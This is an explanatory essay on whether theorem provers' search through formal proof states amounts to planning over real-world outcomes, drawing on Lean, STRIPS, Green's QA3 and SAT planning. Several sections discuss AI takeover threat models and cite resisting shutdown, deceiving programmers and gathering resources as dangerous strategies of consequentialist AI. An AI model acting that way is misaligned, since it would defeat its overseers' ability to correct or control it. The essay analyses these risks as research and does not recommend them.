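# Whether search in a formal proof space counts as planning over real-world outcomes

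## What proof search is, and what it would mean for it to count as planning

An automated theorem prover is a program that searches for proofs of mathematical statements. Many recent provers pair a language model with a proof assistant, which is software in which people and programs write theorems and proofs in a form a machine can check. Proof search resembles planning in that a prover starts from one situation, has a set of permitted moves, and succeeds if it finds a sequence of moves that ends in a situation of the right kind.

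Planning is also central to arguments that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Those arguments concern systems that choose actions for their effects on the physical world, including people. If proof search is planning in that sense, theorem provers are early examples of a worrying kind of system. If it is not, they are evidence that a machine can do very hard intellectual work without that kind of planning. Deciding which is right requires knowing something about how formal proofs work and being clear about what "planning" means.

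### Formal proofs and their checkers

A formal proof includes every step, even those that a proof in a mathematics journal would leave for a trained reader to fill in. Each step applies a rule from a fixed list, and the steps trace back to axioms. Lean is a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft Research in 2013. According to its textbook, logicians showed in the twentieth century that a small set of axioms and rules is enough for nearly every ordinary method of proof.

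When the rules are explicit, a computer can find a proof or verify one that somebody else supplies. Verification is mechanical, but *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Freer and Subramanian (2026), points out that the existence of a proof does not guarantee that any automated method will find it.

The checker is the program that verifies proofs. Lean's developers call theirs the kernel, and the standard version has about 8,000 lines of code. The Lean manual describes it as a component that "does nothing other than check proof terms", a proof term being the complete formal proof written in Lean's logic. Little else in the system needs to be trustworthy. The kernel applies the same test whether the proof came from a person, a language model or a program making random guesses. Freer and Subramanian compare this to cryptography, where one party supplies a certificate and another verifies it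 with little computation. The kernel appeals to AI developers because it either accepts or rejects a proof, whereas feedback on an informal argument is vague.

Kernels sometimes err. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes a bug, fixed that July, through which a malicious program could get the kernel to accept any statement, including false ones. A more ordinary limit is that the kernel doesn't check what a theorem's statement means, which the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats as a separate question from whether the theorem has a valid proof. If a mathematician gets a definition slightly wrong, a prover can return a valid proof of a statement the mathematician didn't intend.

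### Tactics, proof states and search

Long proofs are tedious to write out term by term, so people mostly build them with tactics, commands that change one proof state into another. A proof state is the list of statements still to be proved, each with its available assumptions. (Lean's documentation calls each item on the list a "goal", which is unrelated to an agent's goals.) As the Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Proofs* explains, a tactic either fails, or succeeds and leaves zero or more new statements to prove. When none remain, the proof is complete.

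The *Tactics* chapter of *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* works through a small example. The theorem is "p and (q and p)", where p and q are any two claims. The proof can use two assumptions, that p holds (named hp) and that q holds (named hq).

| Tactic | Effect | Statements still to be proved |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | | p and (q and p) |
| apply And.intro | splits an "and" into its halves | p; q and p |
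| exact hp | closes p with the assumption hp | q and p |
| apply And.intro | splits the remaining "and" | q; p |
| exact hq | closes q with the assumption hq | p |
| exact hp | closes p with the assumption hp | none |

In the background Lean assembles a proof term from these commands and passes it to the kernel.

Nobody has to search for a proof this short. Search becomes necessary because most proof states allow many tactics, some of which do not lead to a proof. To prove "p or q", one picks a side and proves it, and the wrong side may have no proof. Theorem Proving in Lean 4 gives the example of a tactic named generalize, which can replace the 3 in "2 + 3 = 5" with an arbitrary number x. Lean permits this step, but the resulting statement, "2 + x = 5", cannot be proved for arbitrary x, so a prover that takes the step has to undo it.

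Proof search means looking for a sequence of permitted steps that turns a stated theorem into a finished formal proof. The rule for deciding whether a search has succeeded is called its goal test. A Lean prover's search passes this test when no statements remain to be proved and the kernel accepts the proof term.

The search in the table ran backwards, from the theorem to simpler statements. *Tactics*, a chapter in the manual for Rocq, another proof assistant, calls this backward reasoning and contrasts it with forward reasoning, in which one proves simple statements first and then combines them into the theorem. The literature on planning describes a method closely related to backward reasoning.

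### Consequentialist planning

Writers on AI risk often call the planning that concerns them "consequentialist", by which they mean a way of thinking, not the ethical theory of the same name. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online encyclopedia with much early writing on AI alignment, gives the standard definition. A consequentialist predicts the outcomes of each available action, ranks the possible outcomes, and outputs the action it expects to lead to the outcome it prefers.

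The entry illustrates this with the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that prefers whichever future contains the most paperclips. People often infer that such an AI would try to make itself more intelligent. This follows only if the AI can forecast that self-improvement leads to more paperclips than the alternative, ranks futures by their paperclips, and acts on the comparison. Arbital adds that, because forecasts are usually uncertain, a coherent agent also needs a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that the agent can weigh a small chance of a very good outcome against a large chance of a fair one.

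One way to do such planning is backward chaining. The planner starts from a desired outcome, finds an event that would cause it, then finds a cause for that event, and continues until it reaches something it can do now. Formally, this closely resembles working back from a theorem to simpler statements. But a plan links events by causation, whereas a proof links statements by implication, which doesn't require anything to happen in the world.

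Arbital also describes systems that make no forecasts but behave as if they were planning. A program that has learned the video game Pong by trial and error may have no model of what happens if it moves the paddle. It may just repeat responses that won in the past, which keep winning as long as the game stays the same. The entry calls this pseudoconsequentialism, and natural selection is its largest example.

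The definition doesn't specify which domain the outcomes must belong to. Many narrow programs are consequentialists over only one domain, as a chess program is over board positions. People reason across domains. In Arbital's example, someone chooses a chess move to win a game, in order to win a tournament and use the prize money to rent a car to drive to the supermarket for milk. An AI that could learn many domains and follow chains of events from one to the next "would start to be a consequentialist about the real world". A prover that looks ahead through proof states can therefore meet the definition without forecasting anything outside the formal system.

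### Why theorem provers look like a counterexample

According to a well-known argument, AI that can solve hard problems will have to plan, and planning will make it dangerous. *Misalignment and Catastrophe* (2024) considers AI that could dramatically speed up science on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer. Such work involves many new and varied obstacles, and the report concludes that an AI able to do it will be approximately consequentialist, meaning that its behaviour will be well described as taking actions to achieve an outcome. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, goes further, holding that solving problems over a long time horizon is "essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior".

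Arbital attributes dangerous strategies, such as resisting shutdown and deceiving the programmers, to some degree of consequentialism combined with "some degree of grasping the relevant domains". A system that forecasts only proof states does not forecast what happens if someone switches it off, so its planning gives it no reason to prevent a shutdown.

Sceptics have challenged the planning step of the argument. *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, an essay that doubts two familiar stories about how AI might seize power, identifies "Consequentialist Planning" as a fundamental assumption of both and splits it into two claims. The first is that training will by default produce AI with its own preferences about outcomes, which hold across contexts and extend beyond the current training episode. The second is that the AI will plan to bring about the outcomes it most prefers. Someone could accept that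 a prover plans a great deal and still deny that it has such preferences.

Theorem proving challenges the argument's premise that hard intellectual work requires planning over real-world outcomes. It is hard intellectual work, sometimes with long chains of intermediate steps, but it seems to require no beliefs about the future of the physical world. If a machine can prove theorems at a superhuman level without such planning, the premise is too broad, and its defenders have to specify which kinds of intellectual work they mean.

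Ngo and Yudkowsky took up this case in September 2021, in a long written conversation on channels that MIRI had set up. Richard Ngo's intuition was that an AI trained to prove theorems could become far better at it than any human without having goals about real-world outcomes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and much the more pessimistic of the two, replied that human mathematics is full of goals, since people prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones, and that a machine mathematician would need some outer process to give its search a direction. But he allowed that this outer process might be powerful without being reflective. It would plausibly be much easier, he thought, to build a mathematician "capable of superhuman formal theorem-proving but not agentic". (Ngo used "agency" roughly for having large-scale motivations and being able to pursue them for a long time.)

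That is a substantial concession from someone who expects most routes to powerful AI to end in disaster, but he made it only for the task of outputting a machine-readable proof of a given theorem, with no need to explain the theorem to anyone. A prover that proposes its own definitions, or writes explanations that mathematicians must find convincing, has a different task, and his concession does not necessarily cover it.

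### What science asks for beyond theorem proving

Ngo had picked theorem proving as the clear-cut case and hoped to move from there to scientific problems in general, including research on how to make AI safe. Yudkowsky thought the two kinds of problem differed greatly. Together they named three requirements of scientific work that formal theorem proving doesn't have.

People have to read and judge scientific results, whereas the kernel settles whether a formal proof is valid. Ngo guessed this difference himself, and Yudkowsky agreed that it was a factor. When they resumed a few days later, Yudkowsky said that if a system's plans are selected by whether people approve them, the system is still searching for whatever will lead to an outcome, namely the approval. That approval, such as a click on an "approve" button, is an event in the physical world in a way that a valid proof is not.

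Science also requires hypotheses about the real world. Yudkowsky argued that an AI forming such hypotheses is already modelling the world. Ngo answered that modelling the world comes in degrees. Some physics equations are barely distinguishable from mathematics problems, and a file of particle collider results is very unlike what a creature sees and hears while controlling a body.

The remaining item is designing experiments. An experimenter looks for a set-up whose results will depend on which hypothesis is true. Yudkowsky described this as planning, a search for initial conditions that have particular causal consequences. It meets the Arbital definition with physical events as the outcomes, and of the three items it is the clearest example of planning over real-world outcomes.

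A system can have some of these features without the others. Yudkowsky considered an AI that does science only on observations it had no part in producing. Such a system needs hypotheses about the world but designs no experiments, and he called it "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science". He doubted that anyone could use such a restricted system to prevent the danger from other AI, but that doubt is about its usefulness and doesn't change how he ranked the dangers.

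All this came from a conversation, with no experiment behind it, and it describes tasks rather than what goes on inside a system that performs them. Yudkowsky also warned that training might accidentally produce an active scientist, because that happened to be a simple solution to some narrower problem. Still, the list is useful because anyone can compare a particular prover with it and see which items have reappeared.

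### Three readings of "counts as planning"

People who say that proof search is planning, or that it is not, may have quite different claims in mind.

The weakest claim is that proof search has the formal structure of a planning problem. Yudkowsky's most abstract description of what worried him was a search for inputs to a function that produces results, where another function scores the results. Proof search fits this description because the input is a sequence of tactics, the result is a proof state, and the goal test scores that state. Filling in a crossword fits it too. The claim is only about the task, not about how any system performs it.

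A stronger claim is that the prover plans within a closed domain, where fixed rules determine what every action does. This requires the system itself to choose its moves by considering their consequences. A program that tries a tactic, inspects the new proof state and backs out of a dead end does this. A language model that writes a whole proof in one pass is harder to classify, since it might look ahead internally or be closer to the Pong player. Both systems face the same planning problem, so we can't distinguish them by the problem's structure.

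The claim that matters for catastrophe is that the prover plans over real-world outcomes, meaning that its forecasts and preferences concern states of the physical world, including people and computers. Arguments about AI takeover require both physical outcomes and an open action space, one in which actions can have effects that nobody listed. Arbital's *Real-world domain* describes a robot driver that must cope with deer on the road and burst tyres, but acts only by steering, accelerating and braking. Such a driver might kill someone, but it cannot gather resources or recruit help. If it instead ran a hedge fund and paid a human to drive the car, it would be using an open action space.

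Action spaces are normally open outside formal systems. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* illustrates this by listing ways to win a chess game against a living opponent, including some that involve candy or gunfire. Its benchmark for narrow options is a provability oracle, an imagined AI limited to questions about what follows from the standard axioms of set theory. The alignment literature thus uses proof search in its purest form as an example of how narrow an AI's options could be.

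Two common arguments fail once these readings of "planning" are kept separate. One is that proof search is search, search is planning, and planning is dangerous, but the meaning of "planning" changes between the steps. The other is that a prover does not plan because it only manipulates symbols, which overlooks planning over the symbols themselves.

In the 2021 conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky objected to resting much on the distinction. He argued that a planner that solves only hypothetical problems and has no concern for the actual world becomes dangerous if someone gives it the actual world as its next hypothetical, even though nothing inside it has changed. The objection is a good one for a planner that can take in a description of the actual world and return actions for it. It is much weaker for a program whose only inputs are proof states and whose only outputs are tactics. The objection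 is therefore a reason not to trust a planner just because it "doesn't care" about reality, but it doesn't remove the difference in inputs and outputs.

None of the readings settles the question of transfer, which is whether an ability learned on one kind of task carries over to another. They concern only what a system does while it looks for a proof. Yudkowsky suspected that proving theorems draws on reasoning that people also apply to tools and to one another. If he is right, a prover that never considers the world during a proof might still be good at planning in it. A language model may also plan competently because of its other training, with no help from mathematics. A complete record of a harmless proof search would therefore be weak evidence about transfer, and a good score on a test of everyday planning would be weak evidence about what the system does during a proof.

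### What to ask of a prover

The term "theorem prover" covers very different systems. A tree-search prover explores proof states by applying tactics and can do nothing else. An agentic prover is a language-model system that works on proofs with general tools such as files, a command line or other agents. Four questions distinguish the two, and they also apply to any design in between.

- What does its model describe? It may predict only the next proof state, or also how a computer will respond to a command. The subject of the theorem complicates the answer, since the textbook for Lean sees no sharp line between verifying mathematics and verifying a piece of hardware or a network protocol, once somebody has described the system in mathematical terms.
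- What does its goal refer to? Candidates include the kernel's acceptance of one fixed statement, a reward signal during training, and a user's satisfaction with the result.
- What can it do? A list of tactics looks like a closed action space, but the Lean Language Reference warns that tactics and other such code "can perform arbitrary actions when run", so the answer depends on which tactics the prover may write and on where they run.
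- Whom does it model? A prover may represent nobody at all, or it may keep track of a reader, a reviewer, fellow agents or itself.

The actions available to a system don't determine its goal. A system with command-line access may still aim only to have the proof assistant's kernel accept its proof, while a system that can only write text may succeed or fail depending on how a human reader interprets that text.

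## Writing proof search down as a planning problem

The weakest claim about proof search and planning is that the two problems have the same form. Checking this claim requires a definition of a planning problem precise enough to determine whether proving a theorem meets it.

The simplest kind is classical planning, which Kautz and Selman, in *Unifying SAT-based and Graph-based Planning*, describe as planning with complete and certain information. A classical planning problem has five parts:

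- a set of states, S
- a set of actions, A
- a transition function γ, where γ(s, a) is the state that results from taking action a in state s (if a is impossible in s, then γ(s, a) has no value)
- a start state, s₀
- a goal test, which accepts some states and rejects the rest

A plan is a sequence of actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ. Taking a₁ in state s₀ gives state s₁, taking a₂ in s₁ gives s₂, and so on. The plan solves the problem if sₙ passes the goal test.

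According to lecture slides from the University of Washington's computer science department, planners usually assume that nothing changes unless the planner acts, that the planner can observe everything, and that each action takes no time and has one definite result. These assumptions are idealisations for a robot in a real building, but they are almost literally true for a prover. A proof state doesn't change while nobody is working on it, it lists everything that remains to be proved, and the same tactic has the same effect each time. Proof search therefore fits the textbook definition of planning better than the robot problems that inspired that definition.

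### A proof and a robot, step by step

The textbook for Lean includes a proof that "p and q" implies "q and p". Unlike the previous section's example, this theorem contains its assumption within the statement, so the proof begins by extracting it.

| Tactic | Assumptions | Still to be proved |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | none | if p and q, then q and p |
| intro h | h: p and q | q and p |
| cases h, naming the halves hp and hq | hp: p; hq: q | q and p |
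| constructor | hp: p; hq: q | q; p |
| exact hq | hp: p; hq: q | p |
| exact hp | | none |

Each row is a state, and each tactic, together with any names or expressions it needs, is an action. Lean computes the transition function by running the tactic and returning the new proof state. Some actions are impossible in some states. In the second row, for example, "exact h" fails because h has the two halves in the wrong order. The start state is the theorem, and the goal test requires that the list of goals be empty and that the kernel accept the proof.

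A prover could also reach a proof by using constructor before cases. This gives two statements to prove, each with the assumption h still intact. Most tactics affect only the first statement on the list, according to the Lean reference manual, so the prover would have to take h apart twice and would need six tactics instead of five. A prover could also loop, since the revert tactic undoes intro and leads back to the start.

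Suppose a building has three rooms in a row, with a door between each pair of adjacent rooms. A robot is in room 3, a box is in room 1, and the goal is to get the box into room 3.

| Action | Robot | Box |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | room 3 | room 1 |
| go from 3 to 2 | room 2 | room 1 |
| go from 2 to 1 | room 1 | room 1 |
| push from 1 to 2 | room 2 | room 2 |
| push from 2 to 3 | room 3 | room 3 |

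A standard way to write down such actions comes from *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), which describes a planning program for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Each action has preconditions, a list of facts to delete and a list of facts to add. For example, the robot can push the box from room 1 to room 2 only if both are in room 1. The action deletes those two facts and adds that both are in room 2.

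The two tables have the same form, but the problems differ in size. The robot and the box can each be in three places, so their world has only nine states, and a program could visit them all. The number of possible proof states in Lean is unlimited, because a tactic can introduce expressions of any length.

### Why both searches need guidance

A planner with ten options at every step has 10 possible one-step plans, 100 two-step plans and ten billion ten-step plans. The arithmetic is the same whether the options are proof tactics or movements.

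Nilsson and Fikes borrowed their search strategy from an earlier program, the General Problem Solver. They had considered applying every available action to the start state, then to every resulting state, until one passed the goal test, but the tree of states would have been far too large. Their planner instead looks for a difference between the present state and the goal, picks an action that would reduce it, and then tries to reach a state in which that action is possible. In the example, the box isn't in room 3. Pushing it from room 2 would fix that, so the planner first tries to get the robot and the box into room 2.

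Lean's apply tactic matches a theorem's conclusion to the statement to be proved, and the theorem's assumptions become the new statements to prove. The conclusion corresponds to an action's effect in planning, and the assumptions correspond to its preconditions.

Planners and provers can also both postpone a choice. STRIPS can plan for the robot to go somewhere before choosing where, which lets it search through whole families of states at once. In Lean, a prover can show that x = w by going through a middle term that hasn't been chosen yet, written ?b. This leaves two statements to prove, x = ?b and ?b = w. If x = y is already an assumption, using it to prove the first statement sets ?b to y.

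These devices shrink the search but don't determine which of several relevant actions to try first. A person has to supply rules of thumb for that, or a program has to learn them, as Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof does with a neural network.

### Statements that must all be proved

The main structural difference between the examples is that each of the robot's actions leads from one state to one other state, while the constructor tactic turned one statement into two, and the proof needed both.

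Computer scientists draw such problems as an AND/OR tree. A choice between tactics is an OR, because the search can stop once one of them leads to a proof. A tactic that splits a statement into parts is an AND, because every part must be proved. If one part has no proof, the tactic was a mistake even if the other parts were easy to prove, so it often makes sense to attempt the most doubtful part first.

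The table of the proof doesn't show this because it treats the whole list of statements as a single state. That is legitimate and turns the tree back into an ordinary path, but it can waste a lot of work. Suppose a tactic leaves two unrelated statements, each with a three-step proof, and there are ten options at each step. A search that handles the statements separately has to try at most 1,000 sequences for each, or 2,000 in all, while one that treats the remaining proof as a single six-step plan may have to try a million.

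The saving depends on the statements being independent, which they sometimes aren't. For example, x = ?b and ?b = w share ?b, so a value that makes the first easy to prove may make the second impossible.

Robot problems also have goals with several parts, such as getting one box into room 1 and another into room 2. Here interference is the normal case, since the robot may have to shift the first box to make way for the second. Kautz and Selman (1996) describe the hardest planning domains as ones with intricate interactions among actions and among goals. In a proof, barring a shared unknown like ?b, proving q can never make p harder to prove. (Robot planning acquires ANDs of another kind when an action could turn out in several ways and the plan must cover them all.)

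A proof search can still be a planning problem, but a good method for proof search may use something that other planning problems lack, and vice versa.

### From theorem provers to robot plans

Researchers have been turning planning problems into problems of logic since the 1960s. The idea took a practical form at the Stanford Research Institute, where a theorem prover called QA3 produced the plans in Green (1969), in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*. Green's first example is close to the one above: an object is at place b, and somebody wants it at d. QA3 received three axioms, which in slightly simplified notation are:

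- AT(box, b, s₁)
- for every state s, if AT(box, b, s) then AT(box, c, push(box, b, c, s))
- for every state s, if AT(box, c, s) then AT(box, d, push(box, c, d, s))

The expression push(box, b, c, s) stands for the state that results if the robot starts in s and pushes the box from b to c. Green then asked QA3 to prove that there is some state s in which AT(box, d, s) is true.

QA3 proved theorems by assuming the opposite and deriving a contradiction. Suppose that the box is at d in no state whatever. By the third axiom it is also never at c, since otherwise a push would bring it to d. By the second axiom it is never at b. But the first axiom puts it at b in state s₁, which is a contradiction. While deriving this, the program kept a record of which state it was talking about, and by the end the record read:

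s = push(box, c, d, push(box, b, c, s₁))

The plan, read from the inside outwards, is to push the box from b to c and then from c to d. The program filled in the last action first, working backwards from the goal as the Lean proof did.

The same program solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, and a puzzle in which a monkey must push a box under some bananas and climb on it to reach them. It also wrote a short computer program that puts two numbers in order. The correspondence between proofs and plans extends to loops, since a plan with a loop needs a proof by induction. Green pointed out that with an axiom for mathematical induction, the Tower of Hanoi would have a solution for any number of discs, in the form of a program that calls itself. In *How To Clear A Block*, a later work on deriving plans by automated deduction, even clearing a block required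 difficult proofs by induction.

Green's method had a serious weakness because facts about a robot's surroundings, unlike mathematical theorems, can stop being true. When a robot walks to another room, the axiom about walking doesn't imply that the boxes it didn't touch are still where they were. Green therefore had to add axioms for everything that an action leaves unchanged, and QA3 had to use them again after every step. Researchers call this the frame problem. *Robot Problem Solving Without State Variables* (Raphael, 1970) listed it as a major disadvantage of the approach, along with its sensitivity to how people wrote the axioms. Green had also seen this sensitivity with the Tower of Hanoi. Several people wrote axioms from which QA3 never found a solution, while a good set let it solve the three-disc puzzle with hardly any wasted effort.

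STRIPS was a response to these problems. Nilsson and Fikes argued that Green had merged two searches, one through possible states of the world and one for proofs about a single state, and they separated the two. A mechanism outside the logic computed the next state from lists of facts to add and delete, and everything not on the lists stayed the same. The theorem prover, initially meant to be QA3 itself, was used only to answer questions about one state at a time, such as whether the robot could push the box yet or whether the goal already held. The "difference" that guided the planner also came from logic, since it was what remained after the prover failed to show that the goal held.

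A journal version of STRIPS appeared in 1971, and most planning research followed its example for two decades. Kautz and Selman described a widespread belief that general theorem-proving methods were no good for planning. They thought the field had drawn the wrong conclusion, because the problem was the particular kind of logic in Green's system, which scaled badly.

In 1992 they proposed turning a planning problem into a satisfiability problem instead. A satisfiability problem is to decide whether any assignment of values to a set of true-or-false variables makes a given formula true. Translating the three-room problem with a plan of four steps takes 62 variables, with one for each possible fact at each moment, such as "the box is in room 2 at time 3", and one for each possible action at each step. The formula encodes where things are at the start and where the box must be at the end. It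 also requires that each action have its preconditions and effects, that exactly one action occur at a time, and that nothing else change. A general-purpose program called a solver then looks for values that satisfy the formula, and the action variables it sets to true are the plan.

The translation loses nothing if the length is right. The Edinburgh lecture slides *SAT-Based Planning* state that the formula has a solution exactly when the planning problem does, and that every solution corresponds to a plan. With the length fixed at three steps, the formula for the three rooms has no solution, and proving this proves that no three-step plan exists. This reverses the role of proof in Green's work, where a successful proof produced a plan.

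Green's method had been too slow for realistic problems, but Kautz and Selman's worked well. On one problem about stacking blocks, their solver found a plan in 22 seconds, while Graphplan, one of the best specialised planners, took more than seven hours. A different solver proved that no shorter plan existed, although it couldn't find the plan.

According to Kautz's *Deconstructing Planning as Satisfiability* (2006), the approach lost its lead, doing abysmally in the international planning competition of 2000, but won the track for shortest plans in 2004. Nobody had improved the translation in between, and Kautz credits harder competition problems and better solvers. On one airport problem with about 250,000 variables, both 1997 solvers that Kautz tested failed, while a 2003 solver took 28 seconds. The solver improvements came from people working on satisfiability in general, and planning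 benefited because the two problems have the same form.

The translation works only for classical planning, where someone can list every object, fact and action beforehand. Kautz considered having to write out the whole formula in advance its most basic limitation. The translation also needs a maximum plan length. Without one, computer scientists believe planning is harder than satisfiability, because some plans are exponentially long. With a reasonable limit, a plan, like a formal proof, may be hard to find but is quick to check.

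### Lemmas and subgoals

Yudkowsky called human mathematics "very much about goals" because of lemmas, smaller theorems used to prove larger ones. If he is right, provers that use lemmas do something more like deliberate planning than the bare definition requires. Means-end reasoning is choosing one thing because it helps bring about another, so whether a prover's use of a lemma counts depends on why the prover tries to prove that lemma.

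To move four discs from the first peg to the third in the Tower of Hanoi, one can move the top three to the second peg, move the largest disc to the third, and then move the three back on top of it. A solution for three discs is therefore both a lemma in the proof and part of the plan. Green considered two ways for QA3 to get this solution but had tried neither. A person could ask for it first and store it, which Green admitted could be considered cheating because the person has then picked the subproblem. Or the program could find the three-disc solution while searching for the longer one, recognise it and save it.

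In the first case the person does the means-end reasoning. In the second the lemma turns up by luck, and the only means-end reasoning is in keeping it for later. A planner of the kind Nilsson and Fikes designed does more, because it picks a subproblem whose solution would make a useful action possible, and picks it for that reason. This is means-end reasoning in the full sense, even though the planner is a simple program. Lean provers can do the same with the "have" command, which states an intermediate claim, adds it to the statements to be proved and lets the rest of the proof assume it. A prover is doing means-end reasoning when it tries a claim because the main theorem would follow from it.

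A lemma that a program found by chance looks the same in the finished proof as one it searched for. To tell them apart, one has to examine the search, including the lemmas the program tried and dropped, and see whether it abandons a lemma once the theorem can be proved without it.

So Yudkowsky's remark is right about people and can be right about programs, but it supports less than it may seem to, because a lemma's purpose is to help prove another formal statement. A human mathematician usually has further goals. They want the lemma for a theorem, the theorem for a paper, and perhaps the paper for a job. People who hear about "goals" in mathematics may picture all of these. A prover could have the first goal and none of the others, and adding more lemmas would add only more mathematical goals.

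Some lemmas are useful for proving almost any theorem in their area, which is a better argument for taking lemmas seriously. A prover that collected them would be doing something like gathering resources, one of the behaviours that worry writers on AI risk. However, the lemmas would be useful only for proving things.

### Why the same structure can describe different activities

Even if proof search and robot planning have the same structure, a program that does one may not be doing the same kind of thing as a program that does the other. Green's work is the best test of this, since it used a single theorem prover for both.

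QA3 planned for a robot because its axioms described a robot. If "box" and "push" were replaced with arbitrary symbols, the program would make the same inferences in the same order, even though the axioms would no longer describe a robot. Kautz and Selman's solvers are a clearer example, because nothing in their input marked which parts of the formula stood for a goal or an action. In one version, Kautz and Selman removed the actions from the formula, let the solver find a sequence of states, and then worked out which actions would lead from each state to the next. The system as a whole can be said to have planned a delivery route, but it would be odd to say that the solver chose actions for their consequences when its problem contained no actions.

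QA3 was connected to the world through the rest of the robot system. The robot was a cart with a television camera, a range-finder and bumpers. It had no arms, so it could move things only by pushing them. Its sensors supplied facts for the axioms. STRIPS distinguishes an operator, which changes a description during planning, from its associated routine, which turns the robot's wheels. Applying the "push" operator during a search therefore changes only the description and doesn't move any objects.

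The axioms were only approximations of what happened when the routines ran. Green noted that the box might slip against the bumper, that the floor wasn't smooth, and that the robot didn't know how the weight was distributed. The robot therefore had to work in a loop, making a plan, pushing, backing up, checking where the box had ended up, and planning again from there. A proof needs no such loop, because when Lean accepts a tactic, there is no separate physical outcome that could differ from the resulting proof state.

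Doing only logic doesn't make a theorem prover safe, either. QA3 only did logic, and its proofs were instructions for a machine that pushed large objects around a room. A modern prover could do the same if somebody wrote Green's axioms in Lean and passed the answer to a robot. Whether proof search counts as planning over real-world outcomes can therefore change from one theorem to the next, even with the same prover.

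This gives some support to Yudkowsky's warning about giving the actual world to a planner built for hypothetical problems. QA3 used the same method of proof for puzzles about monkeys and for a real robot. But somebody had to write the description of the world, which was hard. In one of Green's problems, the robot had to get a box off a platform by pushing a ramp into place and rolling up it. A single axiom about ramps made this quick to solve but was useless for anything else. A more general set described which surfaces the robot could drive on, by their slope, width and headroom, so the program could infer that a wedge would serve as a ramp. Green warned that with axioms that general, the prover might have to rederive a good part of mathematics or physics to solve a simple problem.

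## Checking whether the search has a model of the world

Green's robot could plan only because somebody had written down what pushing a box would do. Without such a description, a system can't choose an action based on its consequences. To check whether a prover has one, it helps to distinguish the subject of the theorem, such as numbers or a room with a box in it, from the prover's method of predicting what its own tactics will do. A prover can predict exactly what every tactic will do even when its description of the room is wrong.

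### What the proof states describe

The usual way to prove that for every whole number n there is a prime larger than n is to multiply the numbers from 1 to n, add 1, and pick a prime p that divides the result. If p were n or less, it would also divide the product, so it would have to divide 1, which no prime does. Every proof state lists facts about whole numbers, which no event could affect.

A theorem about a chip design is closer to the physical world. A half adder is a small circuit that adds two binary digits, a and b. Its sum output s is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1, and its carry output c is 1 if both are. The theorem is that 2c + s = a + b for all inputs, and a prover can prove this by checking the four cases. For example, if a and b are both 1, then c is 1 and s is 0, so both sides equal 2. Engineers care about the theorem because they want to build the circuit, but the proof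 states describe only a function on zeros and ones. If a factory makes a chip with a broken wire, the theorem is still true of the design but doesn't apply to that chip.

Suppose the axioms describe a room, as in Green's first example, where the theorem is that a box at b can be moved to d. If someone has carried the box away, the theorem still follows from the axioms, but a robot that acts on the proof will fail because the box is no longer at b.

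| Theorem | What the proof states describe | How a valid proof could still mislead | Effects of physical actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is always a larger prime | whole numbers | the definitions are wrong | no |
| The half adder adds correctly | a circuit design | the chip differs from the design | no |
| The box can get to d | a room and a robot | the room differs from the axioms | yes |

Planning needs a model that covers the effects of actions, and only the box theorem includes one. Classifying a real theorem this way requires reading its definitions and axioms, not just its names, because Lean would accept "box" as the name of a number. It also requires knowing how people will use the result. An engineer could make the half adder theorem part of a physical plan by adding axioms about what happens when a machine switches the circuit on.

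Even when the prover works on the box theorem, its moves are tactics, and Lean computes exactly how each one changes the proof state. Lean can't check whether a push would really move the box.

### What physical planning adds

A tree-search prover uses the proof assistant as a perfect simulator. It can run a tactic and undo it, so it doesn't have to predict what the tactic will do.

A robot moving a box through a building faces problems that search in a formal proof space doesn't. It can't see whether there is a second box behind a closed door. Its wheels sometimes slip. A person may walk into the corridor while it works out a route. Its model of the floor may be slightly wrong everywhere, so each push ends a little to the left of where the model predicted. And if it pushes the box down the stairs, it can't undo the push and try something else.

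Small errors add up quickly over a long plan. Suppose each step goes as predicted 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all of the first twenty steps go as predicted is 0.95^20, or about 36%. It falls below half at the fourteenth step and is about 0.6% for a hundred steps. For a twenty-step plan to have a 95% chance of going as predicted, each step would have to go as predicted about 99.7% of the time.

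Reliability does not decay in a comparable way over twenty tactics that Lean has accepted. Each tactic had exactly the effect that Lean reported, and later tactics do not make earlier ones less sound.

The 36% figure understates how well the physical planner can do, because it leaves out any checking during the task. If the robot notices each failure and can repeat the step, it will need about 21 attempts on average to finish all twenty steps. If one failure in ten is beyond repair, like the box on the stairs, the robot will still finish about 90% of the time. Watching and correcting therefore makes up for most prediction errors, but only where mistakes are visible and reversible, and a planner has to know which ones are.

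Provers also face uncertainty, since a permitted tactic can lead to a dead end. If a prover picks the right tactic 95% of the time at each step, its first attempt at a twenty-step proof will succeed only about 36% of the time. But this uncertainty is about what follows from the axioms, so more computation can in principle reduce it. A robot can't work out what is behind a closed door by computing for longer, unless it can infer the answer from something it has already observed.

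### Rules given and rules learned

Two DeepMind game-playing programs fall between Lean, where steps are exact, and a robot, whose steps are uncertain. DeepMind gave AlphaZero (2018) the rules of chess, shogi and Go. MuZero (2020) learned its own model of what moves do in those games and in Atari video games.

AlphaZero works much like a prover that uses a neural network. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes the method in Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine with the same design. The network rates the legal moves and predicts who will win. A tree search uses the ratings to decide which moves to explore and the predictions to judge the positions it reaches, and the engine plays the move that the search visited most. Training on games the engine plays against itself pushes the ratings towards the search's choices and the predictions towards the games'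 results. The network learns only to guide the search. The rules of the game determine the position after each move, much as Lean determines the proof state after each tactic.

Chess has one source of uncertainty that proofs lack, the opponent. The rules determine what each move does but not which move the opponent will choose. AlphaZero's search handles this by assuming the opponent plays the way AlphaZero does.

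MuZero searches without using the rules of the game. It turns the position into a list of numbers, then uses a learned function to compute new numbers from those numbers and a move. The numbers are trained only to give good predictions of rewards, results and moves, so they need not represent the board accurately. To look several moves ahead, MuZero repeatedly applies the function to its own output, so errors can build up as they do in the robot's plan.

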